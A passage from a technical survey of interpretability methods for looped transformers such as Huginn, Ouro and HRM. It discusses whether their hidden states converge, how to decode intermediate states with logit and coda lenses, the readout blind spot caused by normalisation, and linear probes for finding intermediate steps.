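Huginn was the exception, with a correlation of −0.24. Blayney and colleagues attribute this to Huginn rescaling its state at every layer, which stops a few values from growing far larger than the rest. In other transformers, such outliers, called "massive activations", drive the shifts in attention between stages. When they switched off the MLP that produces these activations in retrofitted Llama, its stages no longer resembled those of the ordinary model.

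So a layer probably does the same broad kind of work in each iteration. But the mixing score doesn't measure which tokens a head attends to. A head that attends only to the subject of the sentence and one that attends only to a comma both score 0, so a repeated stage might still involve a different circuit each time.

### What makes a loop settle

Blayney and colleagues also built untrained 12-layer loops that differed only in how they normalised the state and whether they re-read the input. None of the loops settled without re-reading the input. Most settled when they re-read it, but the version with Ouro's arrangement of normalisation steps still did not. Ouro's drift may therefore come from both its normalisation and its being a carry loop, which does not re-read the input.

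The linear term A in the update is part of the explanation. In a carry loop without normalisation, each iteration adds to the old state without shrinking it, so A is the identity matrix and its spectral radius is exactly 1. A re-read loop usually passes the state through a learned matrix first. For a wide network with random initial weights, that matrix has a spectral radius close to σ√D, where σ is the standard deviation of the weights and D is the width. The common Xavier initialisation gives about 0.82. The researchers measured values of 0.24 to 0.52 in trained models, so training had not pushed A into the unstable range, but the spectral radius would have started below 1 anyway.

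In a controlled experiment, the researchers trained several copies of a small Parcae model, replacing A with a single number, ρ, that ranged from 0.25 to 1.0 across the copies. They trained at random depths with a mean of 8 and a maximum of 16, then tested at up to 128 iterations. With ρ = 1.0, the state kept growing, the stages drifted and predictions got worse beyond the training depths. With ρ = 0.25, the state, stages and predictions all remained steady. The copies differed only in ρ, so at least at 140 million parameters, the result ties stability to the repeating stages more directly than any comparison between released models such as Huginn and Ouro, which differ in dozens of ways.

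### Whether Ouro settles

Olszowiec and colleagues seem to contradict the finding that Ouro drifts. They reported that 93% to 96% of tokens settled in Ouro-2.6B, compared with 10% to 19% in Ouro-1.4B and 40% to 62% in Ouro-1.4B-Thinking.

Part of the conflict comes from comparing models of different sizes. Blayney and colleagues found drift in the 1.4B model, and most of its tokens also fail Olszowiec and colleagues' test. The rest comes from the definition of "settled". Olszowiec and colleagues ran Ouro for six iterations and counted a token as settled if its last steps were less than a quarter the size of its first. This measures how sharply the state slows down over six iterations, which doesn't determine whether it converges. Steps of 10, 10, 3, 2 and 2 pass, even if the state keeps moving by 2 forever. Steps that shrink by a fifth each time, such as 1, 0.8, 0.64, 0.51 and 0.41, fail,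 although a state moving this way does converge.

Shrinking steps do not prove convergence. Steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on keep shrinking, but their total grows without limit. Blayney and colleagues saw something similar in Ouro-1.4B, where the steps between iterations became small but the state did not reach a fixed point. The larger Ouro slows down much more than the smaller one within six iterations, but it would take a much longer run to find out whether it has a fixed point.

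Even when the hidden state settles, the model's prediction may have changed during the loop. In Huginn, at least 98% of tokens pass the same test, but the top predicted token changes an average of 1.4 to 1.7 times per token.

### Direction and length

Many studies compare successive states by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, whatever their lengths. This measure can suggest convergence where there is none. Suppose a state starts at (1, 0) and every iteration adds (0, 1). The cosine similarity between the ninth state, (1, 9), and the tenth, (1, 10), is 0.9999, although the state still moves by a full unit each time. Blayney and colleagues saw this in untrained loops that did not receive the input again at each iteration. The state vector grew so long that each update barely changed its direction.

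However, in many transformers each layer rescales the state before using it, so only the direction affects what the layer computes. Kolokolov concludes that direction is the better measure of convergence in such models, but shows that it can still mislead. In his small language models, each layer repeats separately, instead of the whole stack repeating together. He trained one model with exactly two passes per layer and ran it with up to six. Between the second pass and the sixth, the change in direction (one minus the cosine similarity) fell from 0.020 to 0.003. The state's length grew by about 9% per pass, so the relative step, ‖h(t+1) − h(t)‖/‖h(t)‖, fell only from 0.229 to 0.124.

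A halting rule based on the relative step would therefore never stop this model. A rule based on direction would stop it by the fourth or fifth pass, when its predictions were already getting worse. In one training run, the log-loss rose from 2.92 nats at two passes to 4.06 at six. Kolokolov attributes this to the direction converging to one that the output head never received in training. The (1, t) example suggests how that can happen. Its direction converges to (0, 1), the direction of the repeated update, while the original content makes up less and less of the state.

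Kolokolov recommends basing the halting rule on how much the output probabilities change between passes, or training at varied depths so that predictions are stable when the hidden state's direction has settled.

### Orbits, drifts and turning steps

A state can also follow a regular pattern without stopping. Geiping and colleagues found tokens in Huginn whose states circled, which they called orbits, and others whose states drifted steadily in one direction, which they called sliders. In an orbit, unlike in the closed path through the layers, the output of a given layer keeps changing between iterations.

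Blayney and colleagues counted these patterns over the GSM8K test set by comparing each state with the state at the end of a 128-iteration run. They labelled a token an orbit if the similarity rose and fell regularly by at least 0.05, and a slider if it climbed steadily by at least that much. Only 0.02% of Huginn's tokens did not settle. The long system prompt that Geiping and colleagues had used raised this to 0.14%, while the same number of padding tokens raised it only to 0.05%, so the prompt's content mattered as well as its length. The exact percentages depend on the thresholds, which the researchers chose by eye, but orbits and sliders were rare at every setting they tried.

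Tokens that don't settle are rare but can still matter, because one of them might be the number on which the answer depends. With the long prompt, 2.8% of problems contained at least one such token. The stages of inference stayed consistent even in the problem with the largest orbit.

Pappone and colleagues studied smaller transformers with several separate loops in a row. The state took small steps within a loop and moved much further from one loop to the next, which explains the "two-scale" in their title. As training went on, the steps within a loop became smaller and closer to perpendicular to each other. Perpendicular steps add up slowly. A hundred equal steps in mutually perpendicular directions move the state only ten step lengths from its starting point. Pappone and colleagues based their halting rule on how much each step differs from the one before, to avoid stopping while the state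 is still turning. However, a state drifting in a straight line at constant speed takes identical steps, so this rule would halt the loop while the state is still moving.

### Starting from a different state

*Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation* describes a way to measure how path independent a re-read loop is. The experimenter runs the loop on two inputs until each reaches its long-run behaviour, then runs it again on each input, starting from the other input's final state. The score is the average cosine similarity between each input's old and new final states, and a score of 1 means the starting state made no difference. The test doesn't suit carry loops, because swapping the starting states would also swap the inputs.

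One network for solving mazes scored 1.00 on this test and solved every maze. Another scored 0.32 and reached 87% accuracy. When an optimiser searched for the starting states that would make each network perform worst, the second network's accuracy fell to zero, while the first still solved every maze. Networks with higher scores also tended to be more accurate on problems larger than those in training.

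That correlation could have had some other cause, so the researchers retrained 12 networks in ways meant to change the score. Random starting states and random depths raised both the score and accuracy, and a penalty on path independence lowered both. Within the best networks, the score for an individual input also helped predict whether the answer was right, and it can be computed without knowing the correct answer.

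One highly path-independent maze network ended in a repeating cycle of states instead of a fixed point. With an alternative solver, it ended in a different cycle. It got more than 99.9% of its answers right with either solver, so not reaching a fixed point did not hurt its accuracy. A search for fixed points alone would have missed both cycles.

### Stable but wrong

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) is a small re-read loop for puzzles, from the same family as the Sudoku network TRM. Its training method assumes that the state stops changing once the answer is right. In *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, Ren and Liu (2026) found that the state sometimes kept changing after HRM reached the right answer and sometimes settled on a wrong one.

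On hard test puzzles, similar to those in training, HRM never changed a correct solution once it had found one. An earlier study tested only such puzzles and concluded that the fixed-point assumption held. Ren and Liu also tested very easy puzzles, in which only a row or a single cell was blank, and HRM remained stable on only about 75% of them. On some it reached the correct answer and then changed it, and on others it never filled in the one missing digit correctly. Its training data consisted almost entirely of hard puzzles, with few that were nearly complete. Adding a partly solved copy of each training puzzle removed these failures and raised accuracy on the hard test set from 55.0% to 59.9%.

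On hard puzzles, HRM's loss fell smoothly from one iteration to the next when averaged over the test set. On a single puzzle, it typically stayed flat for a long time and then dropped to zero within an iteration or two, if it dropped at all. The average looks smooth because the sudden drops happen at different times on different puzzles, so it gives little information about how HRM solves any one puzzle.

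Ren and Liu plotted trajectories in two dimensions. Some reached the solution almost at once. Others lingered near one point before jumping to the solution, wandered without improving, or settled at a fixed point with a wrong answer. For one puzzle, they started HRM from many places around two fixed points, one with the right answer and one with a wrong answer. Runs that started nearer the right one usually reached the solution in one or two iterations, while runs that started nearer the wrong one remained stuck for a long time or permanently. The answer at the wrong point had fewer repeated digits than the answers around it. Moving from that point straight towards the solution increased the number of repeated digits before reducing it to zero.

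If wrong fixed points trap the model, running it on an equivalent puzzle should sometimes avoid them. Relabelling the digits gives such a puzzle, which HRM processes as a new input. Running nine relabelled versions and taking a majority vote over the runs that halted raised accuracy from 55.0% to 73.2%. Combining this with the easier training puzzles and votes across ten training checkpoints raised it to 96.9%.

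Ren and Liu conclude that HRM is guessing rather than reasoning, but the evidence for traps is stronger than the evidence for guessing. A flat loss shows only that the output isn't improving. In the toy network, u rose for three iterations before v, the number the head reads, changed. A plot of two dimensions could likewise miss steady progress in the others. To rule out such hidden progress, someone would have to search the full state during the plateau for partial results and test whether HRM uses them.

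### Training a loop to settle

HRM's training method depends on fixed points because it uses a shortcut to compute gradients. In the toy network, the fixed point is u = 2x, so a small increase in x raises the final u by twice as much. This 2 is the sum 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, where each term is the effect of x entering one iteration further back. Backpropagating through only the last iteration gives 1, and through the last two gives 1.5. With larger states, J replaces 0.5, and the terms shrink quickly if its spectral radius is well below 1. HRM's training method keeps only the first term, which is a reasonable approximation if the state is at a fixed point and J is small there.

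Truncating the gradient can also help create the fixed point. Huang and colleagues trained Huginn-style models at a fixed depth of five iterations and then tested them in two ways. First, they ran the loop for 64 iterations. Second, they changed how the model stores keys and values, the vectors through which attention reads earlier tokens. A looped model normally stores a separate set of these for every iteration, but they kept only the final set, so later tokens had to use it in all of their iterations. If the states are near fixed points, neither change should matter much.

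| Gradient in training | Rise in perplexity at 64 iterations | Rise in perplexity with only the final keys and values |
|---|---|---|
| Through all five iterations | more than 25% | 21% |
| Through the last two | at most 2% | at most 3% |

(Perplexity is the exponential of the log-loss, so lower is better.) A likely reason is that the full gradient can fit each iteration to its position in a five-step sequence, while the truncated gradient trains only the last two iterations to improve whatever state they receive.

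The test with keys and values is an intervention, so it is also useful for interpretation. If a model does equally well with only the final set, later tokens don't depend on anything specific to the earlier tokens' intermediate states. Huang and colleagues cite a result in which this replacement hardly affected Huginn's accuracy on GSM8K but made Ouro's collapse at four iterations. So in Ouro, a circuit that spans several tokens may well pass through intermediate states, and a researcher who studied only the final ones would miss it.

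Varying the training depth also encourages the hidden state to settle, but somewhat reduces accuracy at any one depth. Huang and colleagues let training adjust the distribution of depths to favour those that gave good predictions, and added a term to keep the distribution broad. They also changed how the loop combines its input with the carried state. The carried state can contain a component along the input's direction, which strengthens or partly cancels the input when the two are added. If the input is (1, 0) and the carried state is (−0.6, 2), their sum is (0.4, 2), so more than half of the input is cancelled. Removing that component from the carried state before adding gives (1, 2). This lowered perplexity by 0.3% to 1.4% compared with the best existing method.

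A loop can settle quickly because its later passes do very little. Kolokolov's models had learned gates that scaled every pass after the first. When the training depths ranged from one to six passes, the gates fell to between 0.1 and 0.5, because the model had to be usable after a single pass and did most of its computation there. When the depths ranged from two to four, most gates were higher, the first steps were about five times larger, and the direction still settled. If a state barely moves after the first pass, researchers should check whether that pass has already done the computation.

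A looped model also doesn't need a fixed point to perform well. Huang and colleagues' 1.6-billion-parameter model, trained at exactly five iterations, scored 50.6% on GSM8K when it kept the keys and values from every iteration and 21.2% when it kept only those from the final one. Much of its accuracy depended on the intermediate states, so an explanation of its answers has to come from those five iterations rather than from a fixed point.

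## Reading intermediate states through the model's own output layers

The quickest way to find out what a loop's states contain, whether or not the loop settles, is to pass an intermediate state through the layers that normally produce the model's output. This requires no extra training and little compute. However, those layers were trained on only some of the loop's states, and may produce nonsense on the others.

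### The logit lens and the coda lens

The logit lens applies the model's final normalisation and output head to a hidden state h:

z = W Norm(h), where Norm(h) = g × h / rms(h)

Here rms(h) is the root mean square of the numbers in h, g is a learned list of weights that rescales each number separately, and W is the output head's matrix. This normalisation is called RMSNorm, and most current language models use it. In models with a coda, C, the coda lens passes the state through it first:

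z = W Norm(C(Norm(h)))

In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied both lenses to Huginn. They normalised the state both before and after the coda, to match Huginn's code.

To use either lens, a researcher runs the loop to the chosen iteration, takes the state at the token just before the one of interest, and computes z. The researcher can then list the highest-scoring tokens or follow the rank of one token across iterations, where rank 1 is the highest. At the last iteration, the lens must reproduce the model's own logits. If it doesn't, a normalisation is probably missing or is applied twice.

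With Ouro, it is easy to apply the final normalisation twice by mistake. Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Rather Than Normalisation Keeps Depth Reusable in Looped Language Models*, counted how often each normalisation ran and found that Ouro applies the final one at the end of every iteration. A state saved after that point is already normalised, so it only needs to be multiplied by the output matrix W.

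The score of a single token may not identify an answer that spans several. If a model writes numbers digit by digit, a high score for "3" fits 3, 34 and 37 equally well. Sesodia and colleagues therefore scored each possible answer by the probability of all its digits and the delimiter that follows them.

The peak probability also depends on whether one averages over prompts before or after taking the peak. Suppose the lens gives the correct token a probability of 0.9 at one iteration and 0.1 at the next on one prompt, and the reverse on another. Averaging over prompts first gives 0.5 at both iterations, while averaging each prompt's peak gives 0.9. Liang and colleagues average over prompts first, so the peak they report is lower than the average of the per-prompt peaks when prompts peak at different iterations.

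### Which states the output layers can decode

At the end of an iteration in Ouro, the logit lens is a legitimate readout because it repeats the calculation that deep supervision trained, and it gives exactly the prediction the model would make if forced to exit there. Training never applied the output head to states in the middle of the block, so those states can take any form the next layer can use. Wang and Reid found that the lens's top token in mid-loop matched the token Ouro went on to output at only 1% to 7% of positions, compared with 64% to 71% at the ends of iterations.

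Ordinary transformers have the same problem. In an example from *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), the logit lens produced nothing interpretable from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. The tuned lens, which learns a separate translation for each layer, produced sensible predictions from earlier layers. The earlier states contained information about the next token in a form that the output head could not decode directly.

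In Huginn, applying the coda lens at the end of an iteration gives the prediction the model would make if it were forced to exit there. Huginn was trained with random depths, so its coda was trained on states from many iterations. The logit lens skips the coda, so training does not guarantee that it works anywhere in the loop.

A valid readout of an intermediate state can still differ greatly from the final output. When Liu and colleagues passed Huginn's intermediate states through its coda and head, the answer after the first iteration differed from the final answer on 51% of ARC-Challenge questions, and the answer after the sixteenth differed on 7%. The earlier answers are the model's real predictions at those depths, so the differences are not readout errors.

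Liu and colleagues also found a sign that the coda discards part of the state. Their decoding method pushes the final prediction away from an early one. Huginn's first iteration was the best source for the early prediction when they computed the difference between the two from logits. When they used hidden states instead, the sixth iteration was best, raising accuracy by 0.83 percentage points, while the first lowered it by 0.58. They attribute this to the random noise that Huginn starts from, which is still present in the early states but which the coda removes.

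### Looking for arithmetic steps in Huginn

Lu and colleagues used the lenses to look for a chain of intermediate results in Huginn. Their test set had 2,000 questions, each with three one-digit numbers, such as "What is (9 + 8) * 2?" A system message and four examples made the model answer immediately, so any intermediate result had to stay in the hidden state. Running for 16 iterations, Huginn got only 19% of the questions right.

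The two lenses gave different results for the same states. For one question, the table lists the five highest-scoring tokens after each of Huginn's four core layers in the sixteenth iteration.

| Core layer | Logit lens | Coda lens |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5, 3, 1, answer, None | answer, answers, tru, clarification, spa |
| Second | 5, 3, 6, unity, answer | answer, answers, Answer, answering, tru |
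| Third | 5, 3, unity, 6, 1 | 5, answer, 6, 7, 3 |
| Fourth | inc, unity, friendships, igne, impulse | 6, 5, 1, 7, 2 |

The pattern held over 100 questions. With the logit lens, a large share of the top tokens from the first three layers could begin a number, but almost none from the fourth could. With the coda lens, nearly all the top tokens from the fourth layer could begin a number, but almost none from the first two could. The rank of the token that Huginn eventually chose therefore rose and fell every four layers. These swings may only reflect how well the lens suits each layer, but a graph of them could make it look as if the model reached its answer and lost it again in every iteration.

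The coda lens works best on the fourth layer because that is the only core layer whose output normally goes to the coda. Lu and colleagues suggest that this output differs from the others because it also has to feed the first layer of the next iteration. That might explain why the logit lens fails on it. But in Wang and Reid's data from eight chat prompts, the logit lens gave the model's next token the most probability at the fourth layer of each iteration, although never more than about 0.045. The results may conflict because the two studies used different prompts and measures.

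To look for step-by-step computation, Lu and colleagues used only the layer that suited each lens best, which was the third for the logit lens and the fourth for the coda lens. They tested the 67 questions that Huginn answered correctly and whose intermediate and final results were different single digits. For 2 * 3 + 1, the intermediate result is 6 and the answer is 7. If the model worked in steps, 6 should rise in rank first and 7 later. Instead, both rose quickly in the first few iterations, and the final answer generally ranked higher. For most questions, their order reversed around the sixth iteration. Lu and colleagues thought the model might be re-evaluating its answer then, but left the question to future work.

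They conclude only that there is little evidence of a hidden chain of steps. Their baseline was the word "the", but an unrelated digit would have been a better comparison, because every digit probably rises once the model is about to answer with a number. They also read only the last position of the prompt. The model could have computed 2 * 3 at an earlier token, as soon as both numbers had appeared, and passed on the result through attention.

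When Huginn couldn't write out its working, more iterations barely improved its accuracy on GSM8K, which rose from 3.11% with 4 iterations to 4.93% with 32 and stayed below 5% with 256. When it could write out its working, it scored 24.87% under strict matching and 38.13% under lenient matching, with 64 iterations. The large gain from looping that Geiping and colleagues found on GSM8K therefore depended on written steps. The low accuracy without written working is better evidence than the ranks are that Huginn can't do long calculations internally, because measuring it doesn't require a lens. But GSM8K problems usually take several steps, so we can't infer much from it about whether Huginn can do two steps internally.

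A later and much smaller study reaches a more optimistic conclusion. BlueDot Impact's *Interpreting Latent Reasoning in the Depth-Recurrent Transformer* describes a 30-hour project in which von Busch (2026) independently devised the coda lens and tried it on a few prompts. Given 732 + 359, Huginn correctly output 1091. For the third digit, the top token was 0 at iteration 22 and 9 from iteration 23 onward, so stopping at 16 iterations would have given a wrong answer.

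Applying the coda lens at the end of an iteration gives the same output as forcing the model to exit there, so this is direct evidence that Huginn revised its answer late in the loop. The 0 was an earlier guess at the same digit, not an intermediate step, so the result doesn't contradict Lu and colleagues. A few prompts can't show how often such revisions happen.

### What the training loss leaves out

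Even at the end of an iteration, part of the state has no effect on the logits. In *Dense Supervision Is Not Enough*, Sharma and Vu (2026) studied one such part, the state's overall scale, and called the problem the "readout blind spot".

RMSNorm divides a state by its own size. If all the weights in g are 1, it turns both (3, 4) and (30, 40) into (0.85, 1.13), so the two states give the same logits and the same training loss, L. Since L(αh) is the same for every positive α, its derivative with respect to α is zero. By the chain rule, that derivative at α = 1 is

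∇L(h) · h = 0

The gradient is therefore at right angles to the state. It can change the state's direction, but it never pushes directly for a larger or smaller state. (Real normalisations add a tiny constant before dividing, so the product is very small rather than exactly zero.)

The state's scale affects how easily later iterations of the loop can change its direction. In the common "pre-norm" design, each layer normalises its input, so the size of its output depends mainly on the state's direction. The layer then adds this output to the unnormalised state. An update of (1, 1) turns (10, 0) by about 5° but (1000, 0) by only 0.06°. The logit lens gives the same reading for both states, but later iterations can change the first prediction much more easily than the second.

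The losses at later iterations depend on the current scale because the scale affects how far the state can turn. Sharma and Vu estimate that this indirect signal is proportional to 1/scale, so it is weakest when the state is already too large.

They tested the argument by training models with 44 million and 129 million parameters on Wikipedia articles. The models looped four times with no normalisation between iterations. The researchers varied whether the loss covered only the last iteration or all four, and whether the model normalised the state before the output head. In one version they kept RMSNorm but added a penalty on the state's size.

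| Loss applied to | Normalisation before the head | Final state size, 44M | Final state size, 129M | Perplexity, 44M | Perplexity, 129M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last iteration | RMSNorm | 5,674 | 5,997 | 5.40 | 4.88 |
| Last iteration | none | 15 | 24 | 5.30 | 4.92 |
| Every iteration | RMSNorm | 39,207 | 56,051 | 6.04 | 5.35 |
| Every iteration | none | 44 | 77 | 5.38 | 4.92 |
| Every iteration | RMSNorm at the last iteration only | 57 | 83 | 5.42 | 4.93 |
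| Every iteration | RMSNorm, with size penalty | 17 | 22 | 5.44 | 4.91 |

With RMSNorm, giving the intermediate iterations their own loss made the states seven to nine times larger, though the exact size varied a lot between training runs. This is evidence against the explanation that the states grew because those iterations had no loss. Removing RMSNorm kept the states small but also changed the size of the logits. The penalty is a cleaner test because it made the states smaller with RMSNorm still in place. Direct measurements agreed with the derivation. About a hundred-millionth of the gradient lay along the state with RMSNorm, compared with around 5% to 7% without it.

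The growth in the state's size carried almost no useful information. When Sharma and Vu rescaled each token's state to the size it had after the first iteration, the log-loss of the RMSNorm models rose by at most 0.0005. But large states made the later iterations nearly useless. With a loss at every iteration and RMSNorm, the 44M model's perplexity was 5.58 after one iteration and 5.59 after four. Without the normalisation, it improved from 5.14 to 4.94. A lens reading that barely changes after the first iteration may therefore come from a state that has grown too large for later iterations to change its direction much, rather than from a finished computation. Recording the state's size at every iteration helps distinguish these cases.

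Ouro-1.4B's output is also insensitive to the scale of its final state, since multiplying that state by anything from 0.1 to 10 left the log-loss essentially unchanged. But the released model normalises its state between iterations, so the scale cannot build up. Sharma and Vu's controlled evidence comes from small models without that normalisation.

### Telling an unreadable result from a missing one

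When a lens shows nothing, the state may hold the information in a form the output head cannot decode, or the information may be gone. Training a new probe on the same states can tell these cases apart, at least for information that a linear classifier can extract.

In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe on looped models' hidden states predicted whether the eventual answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758, while the model's confidence in its output tokens scored only 0.515. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct case is ranked above a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is guessing. Part of the probe's success may come from detecting hard questions, but even that information was present in the hidden states and nearly absent from the output confidence.

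Viakhirev and colleagues found a case in which the information was mostly gone. They removed Ouro's normalisation between iterations but kept the one before the output head, so only the states fed back into the loop changed. With a single iteration, nothing is fed back, so the altered and original models gave identical results. The task was to evaluate Boolean circuits. The two possible answers were equally common, and each prompt included four solved examples.

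After four iterations, the altered Ouro-2.6B got none right. Guessing between the two answers would have scored 0.5, so a score of zero means that its top token was neither answer. Its output probabilities were about as spread out as an even choice among 4,400 tokens. This showed that the readout had failed, but the answer could still have been in the state. The researchers therefore trained a new linear probe on the states after the fourth iteration, and a control probe on shuffled answers.

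| Ouro-2.6B after four iterations | Model's own accuracy | New probe | Probe trained on shuffled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 0.642 | 0.674 | 0.555 |
| Normalisation between iterations removed | 0 | 0.556 | 0.519 |

The probe on the original states did slightly better than the model. On the altered states, it scored close to its control, and in Ouro-1.4B it scored below the control (0.485 against 0.525). A new linear readout could not recover the answer, so the old head was not the only problem. If the probe had stayed near 0.67 while the model scored zero, the head would have been the only problem. This evidence is limited because even the original model was only modestly better than guessing, and the altered state might hold the answer in a form that a linear probe cannot extract.

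Runaway growth did not cause this failure. The altered models' states never grew to more than about twice their size after the first iteration.

Viakhirev and colleagues measured how much of the damage a new head could repair. They trained small models with the normalisation between iterations, then removed it, which lowered median accuracy on the circuits from 0.998 to 0.639. Retraining only the head and its normalisation raised accuracy to 0.756, recovering about a third of the loss, and ten times as much retraining hardly helped further. This may overstate the repair, because the same retraining also improved accuracy at one iteration, where there was no damage.

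Retraining the block's last layer as well recovered all the lost accuracy. Viakhirev and colleagues conclude that the damage lies in that layer and the head together. However, the layer runs in every iteration, so retraining it also changes how the loop computes the answer. The full recovery therefore doesn't prove that the damaged states already contained the answer.

Models trained without the normalisation from the start did not have this problem. They scored 0.999 at their training depth of four iterations and 0.981 at sixteen, while models trained with it scored 0.963 and 0.618. So the head can decode states from a loop without this normalisation, provided they resemble the states it received in training. This resemblance is the "agreement" in the paper's title. An experiment that alters the loop can therefore produce states that the head can't decode, so a blank output after an intervention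 does not prove that the intervention removed the answer.

### What to do when a lens finds nothing

The quickest checks come first, and each one rules out a simpler explanation than absence.

1. Change the layer. Start with the end of an iteration, where training is most likely to have fitted the output layers to the state, then try the neighbouring layers. The result may also be at an earlier token.
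2. Change the decoder. If the model has a coda, include it. For states inside the block, train a translation for each layer, as the tuned lens does. Test every decoder on something the state must contain, such as the final answer late in the loop.
3. Train a probe on that layer and iteration. Compare it with a probe trained on shuffled labels and, if the experiment altered the model, with a probe on the unaltered model. If the probe clearly beats the shuffled control, the information is present and the lens missed it.
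4. Consider absence only if the probe also fails. A linear probe can miss information in a more complicated form, so the result supports absence only at the positions and iterations tested, and only for information that such a probe could have found.

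## Finding intermediate results with trained probes

Decoding a hidden state with the model's own output layers can miss an intermediate result that the state holds in another form. A linear probe can find such results because it learns a new decoding from examples, but training it requires the correct value of every intermediate step. Those values are rarely available for natural text, so most of the evidence comes from small networks trained on artificial tasks.

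### Designing the test

The task should have steps that the network can't merge, unlike those in the remainder task that Liang and colleagues used. When every step was instead a permutation, which never maps two different values to the same one, the successful re-read networks held much more complete sets of intermediate values.

For a step with 16 possible results, the probe computes

softmax(Ah + b)

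where h is the state of one token at one virtual layer. Training adjusts only A and b and leaves the network frozen. Each combination of virtual layer and step gets its own probe, so a network with 32 virtual layers and a task with eight steps need 256 probes. Comparing their scores shows where each result first becomes readable.

Questions that share a prompt must all go in either the training data or the test data. Otherwise the probe may score well by recognising a prompt it saw in training. Jan Kirin reports in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* that randomly splitting related examples inflated the results of an earlier paper.

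A probe may also score highly because of its own ability to learn. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to tag words by part of speech, then trained them again on random tags, with each word keeping the same tag wherever it occurred. They defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones.

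| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The hidden layer hardly improved accuracy on the real tags, but it made the probe much better at memorising arbitrary ones. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), low selectivity means that we can't tell what the probe has exploited. The information may still be present.

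A simpler control is to shuffle the labels across examples. This removes every link between state and label, so even a powerful probe should score near chance on new examples. The control detects faults in the data or the scoring, but it doesn't measure how much a probe can memorise. In one of Kirin's experiments, probes trained on shuffled labels scored 0.33 to 0.42, although chance was 0.28. Kirin has not found the reason, and compares each probe with its own control instead of with chance.

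Other controls test for particular shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether patching a state from a written chain of thought would succeed. Patches from early in the chain succeeded more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. One control gave all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels within each position. Similar controls make sense for looped networks, where a probe could score well just by detecting the iteration number.

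Using random labels to test a probe assumes that success on them must come from the probe alone, an assumption that *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions. Its new type of probe scored 74% on random word tags, which would make it the least selective probe tested, but the paper's other comparisons suggested the opposite.

### Following links around a cycle

Sesodia and colleagues used a task called permutation traversal. The prompt lists, in shuffled order, 16 links that join 16 nodes in a single cycle. A question then gives a starting node and a number of links to follow. In their example, starting from node 3 and following four links gives

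3 → 11 → 6 → 2 → 9

The answer is 9, and the intermediate results are 11, 6 and 2. The training loss never scored these intermediate nodes as steps. Every prompt has a new cycle, so a probe can't learn the results from the starting node alone.

Their main looped network, written 4×8, runs four layers eight times. They compared it with an "untied" network, an ordinary stack of layers with separate weights. Both execute 32 layers, but the looped network has 3.2 million parameters and the untied one has 25.7 million. The table counts the training runs, each with a different random seed, that reached at least 80% accuracy at every distance from 1 to 15 links.

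| Learning rate | Looped 4×8 | Untied 32-layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 0.0003 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 0.0001 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The untied network can also solve the task, but over a narrower range of learning rates than the looped network. At the highest rate, the looped network solved it, but the untied network did so only when the researchers added a loss at layers 8, 16 and 24, and then in two of five runs. On cycles of 32 nodes, one of three looped runs learned to follow up to six links, and none of the other looped or untied runs got past one.

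The two designs differed in more than weight sharing. The looped network received a learned marker for each iteration, and its attention and MLP outputs started at zero. Three of four looped runs still solved the task without the markers.

### A staircase of decodable steps

Sesodia and colleagues probed the token just before the answer. They trained the probes on 4,000 prompts with five questions each, tested them on another 1,000 prompts, and called a node decodable once its selectivity reached 0.5. Their control with shuffled labels never scored above 0.19, compared with about 0.06 for chance. The next table shows where each node first became decodable on four-link questions, in three runs of each network at a learning rate that worked for both.

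| Node | Looped 4×8, virtual layer | Untied, layer |
|---|---|---|
| After one link | 7–8 | 17–26 |
| After two links | 10–13 | 25–28 |
| After three links | 12–20 | 29–32 |
| Answer | 16–24 | 30–31 |

In the looped network, each node appeared a few layers after the previous one. In the untied network, nearly all the nodes appeared in the last eight layers. The probes read only one token, however, so they would have missed any computation that the untied network's first 24 layers did at other tokens.

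The number of links a network followed per iteration depended on how many iterations it had. On eight-link questions, two of the three networks with 16 iterations followed about one link per iteration and finished by iteration 12. With eight iterations, the first link took about two iterations, and a later iteration covered two links. Networks with four iterations followed several links in each iteration.

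A network could also take a shortcut on a cycle, since following twelve links forward leads to the same node as following four links back. Probes on a network with 16 iterations showed that it followed the longer forward route. All twelve forward nodes became decodable, with peak selectivity between 0.92 and 0.96, while selectivity for the nodes on the backward route peaked at 0.29.

In one 4×8 run, the output head also followed the walk. For steps 4 to 7, it gave the node for step t a probability of 0.53 to 1.00 after iteration t. This is the same model in which probes could still detect nodes the walk had passed, even after the head stopped giving them high probability.

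### Whether the network uses the steps

In their donor-patching test, Sesodia and colleagues used six-link questions and a donor run with the same cycle but a different starting node. They replaced the states at the token before the answer and at the answer's first digit, because patching only the earlier token rarely changed the second digit of a two-digit answer.

The share of answers that matched the donor's reached 1.00 in all three featured runs. One of them reached it only when patched after iteration 6, when a network following one link per iteration would already have finished, so that run is weaker evidence about intermediate steps. Of the two runs not featured, one reached 0.97 when patched after iteration 2, and the other, which had not fully learned the task, stayed between 0.46 and 0.70.

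These patches show that the copied states determine which walk the network finishes, but not which information in those states matters. Because the cycle was the same in both runs, the network could have reached the donor's answer from the donor's starting node, its current node or an answer it had already computed.

A donor with a different cycle can separate these possibilities. If the next step uses the current node, the network should continue from the donor's node along the receiver's links. This happened above chance in only one of five 4×8 runs, and in at most 19% of that run's answers. One possible reason is that the state identifies a node partly by where its link appears in the donor's prompt, which wouldn't help in another prompt.

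Liang and colleagues had more success with a similar test in their re-read network. When they copied in the state that held another example's current entity, the network applied the next relation from the original example to that entity. Their network had learned one set of relations in its weights, so an entity led to the same next entity in every prompt, whereas the links in permutation traversal change from prompt to prompt.

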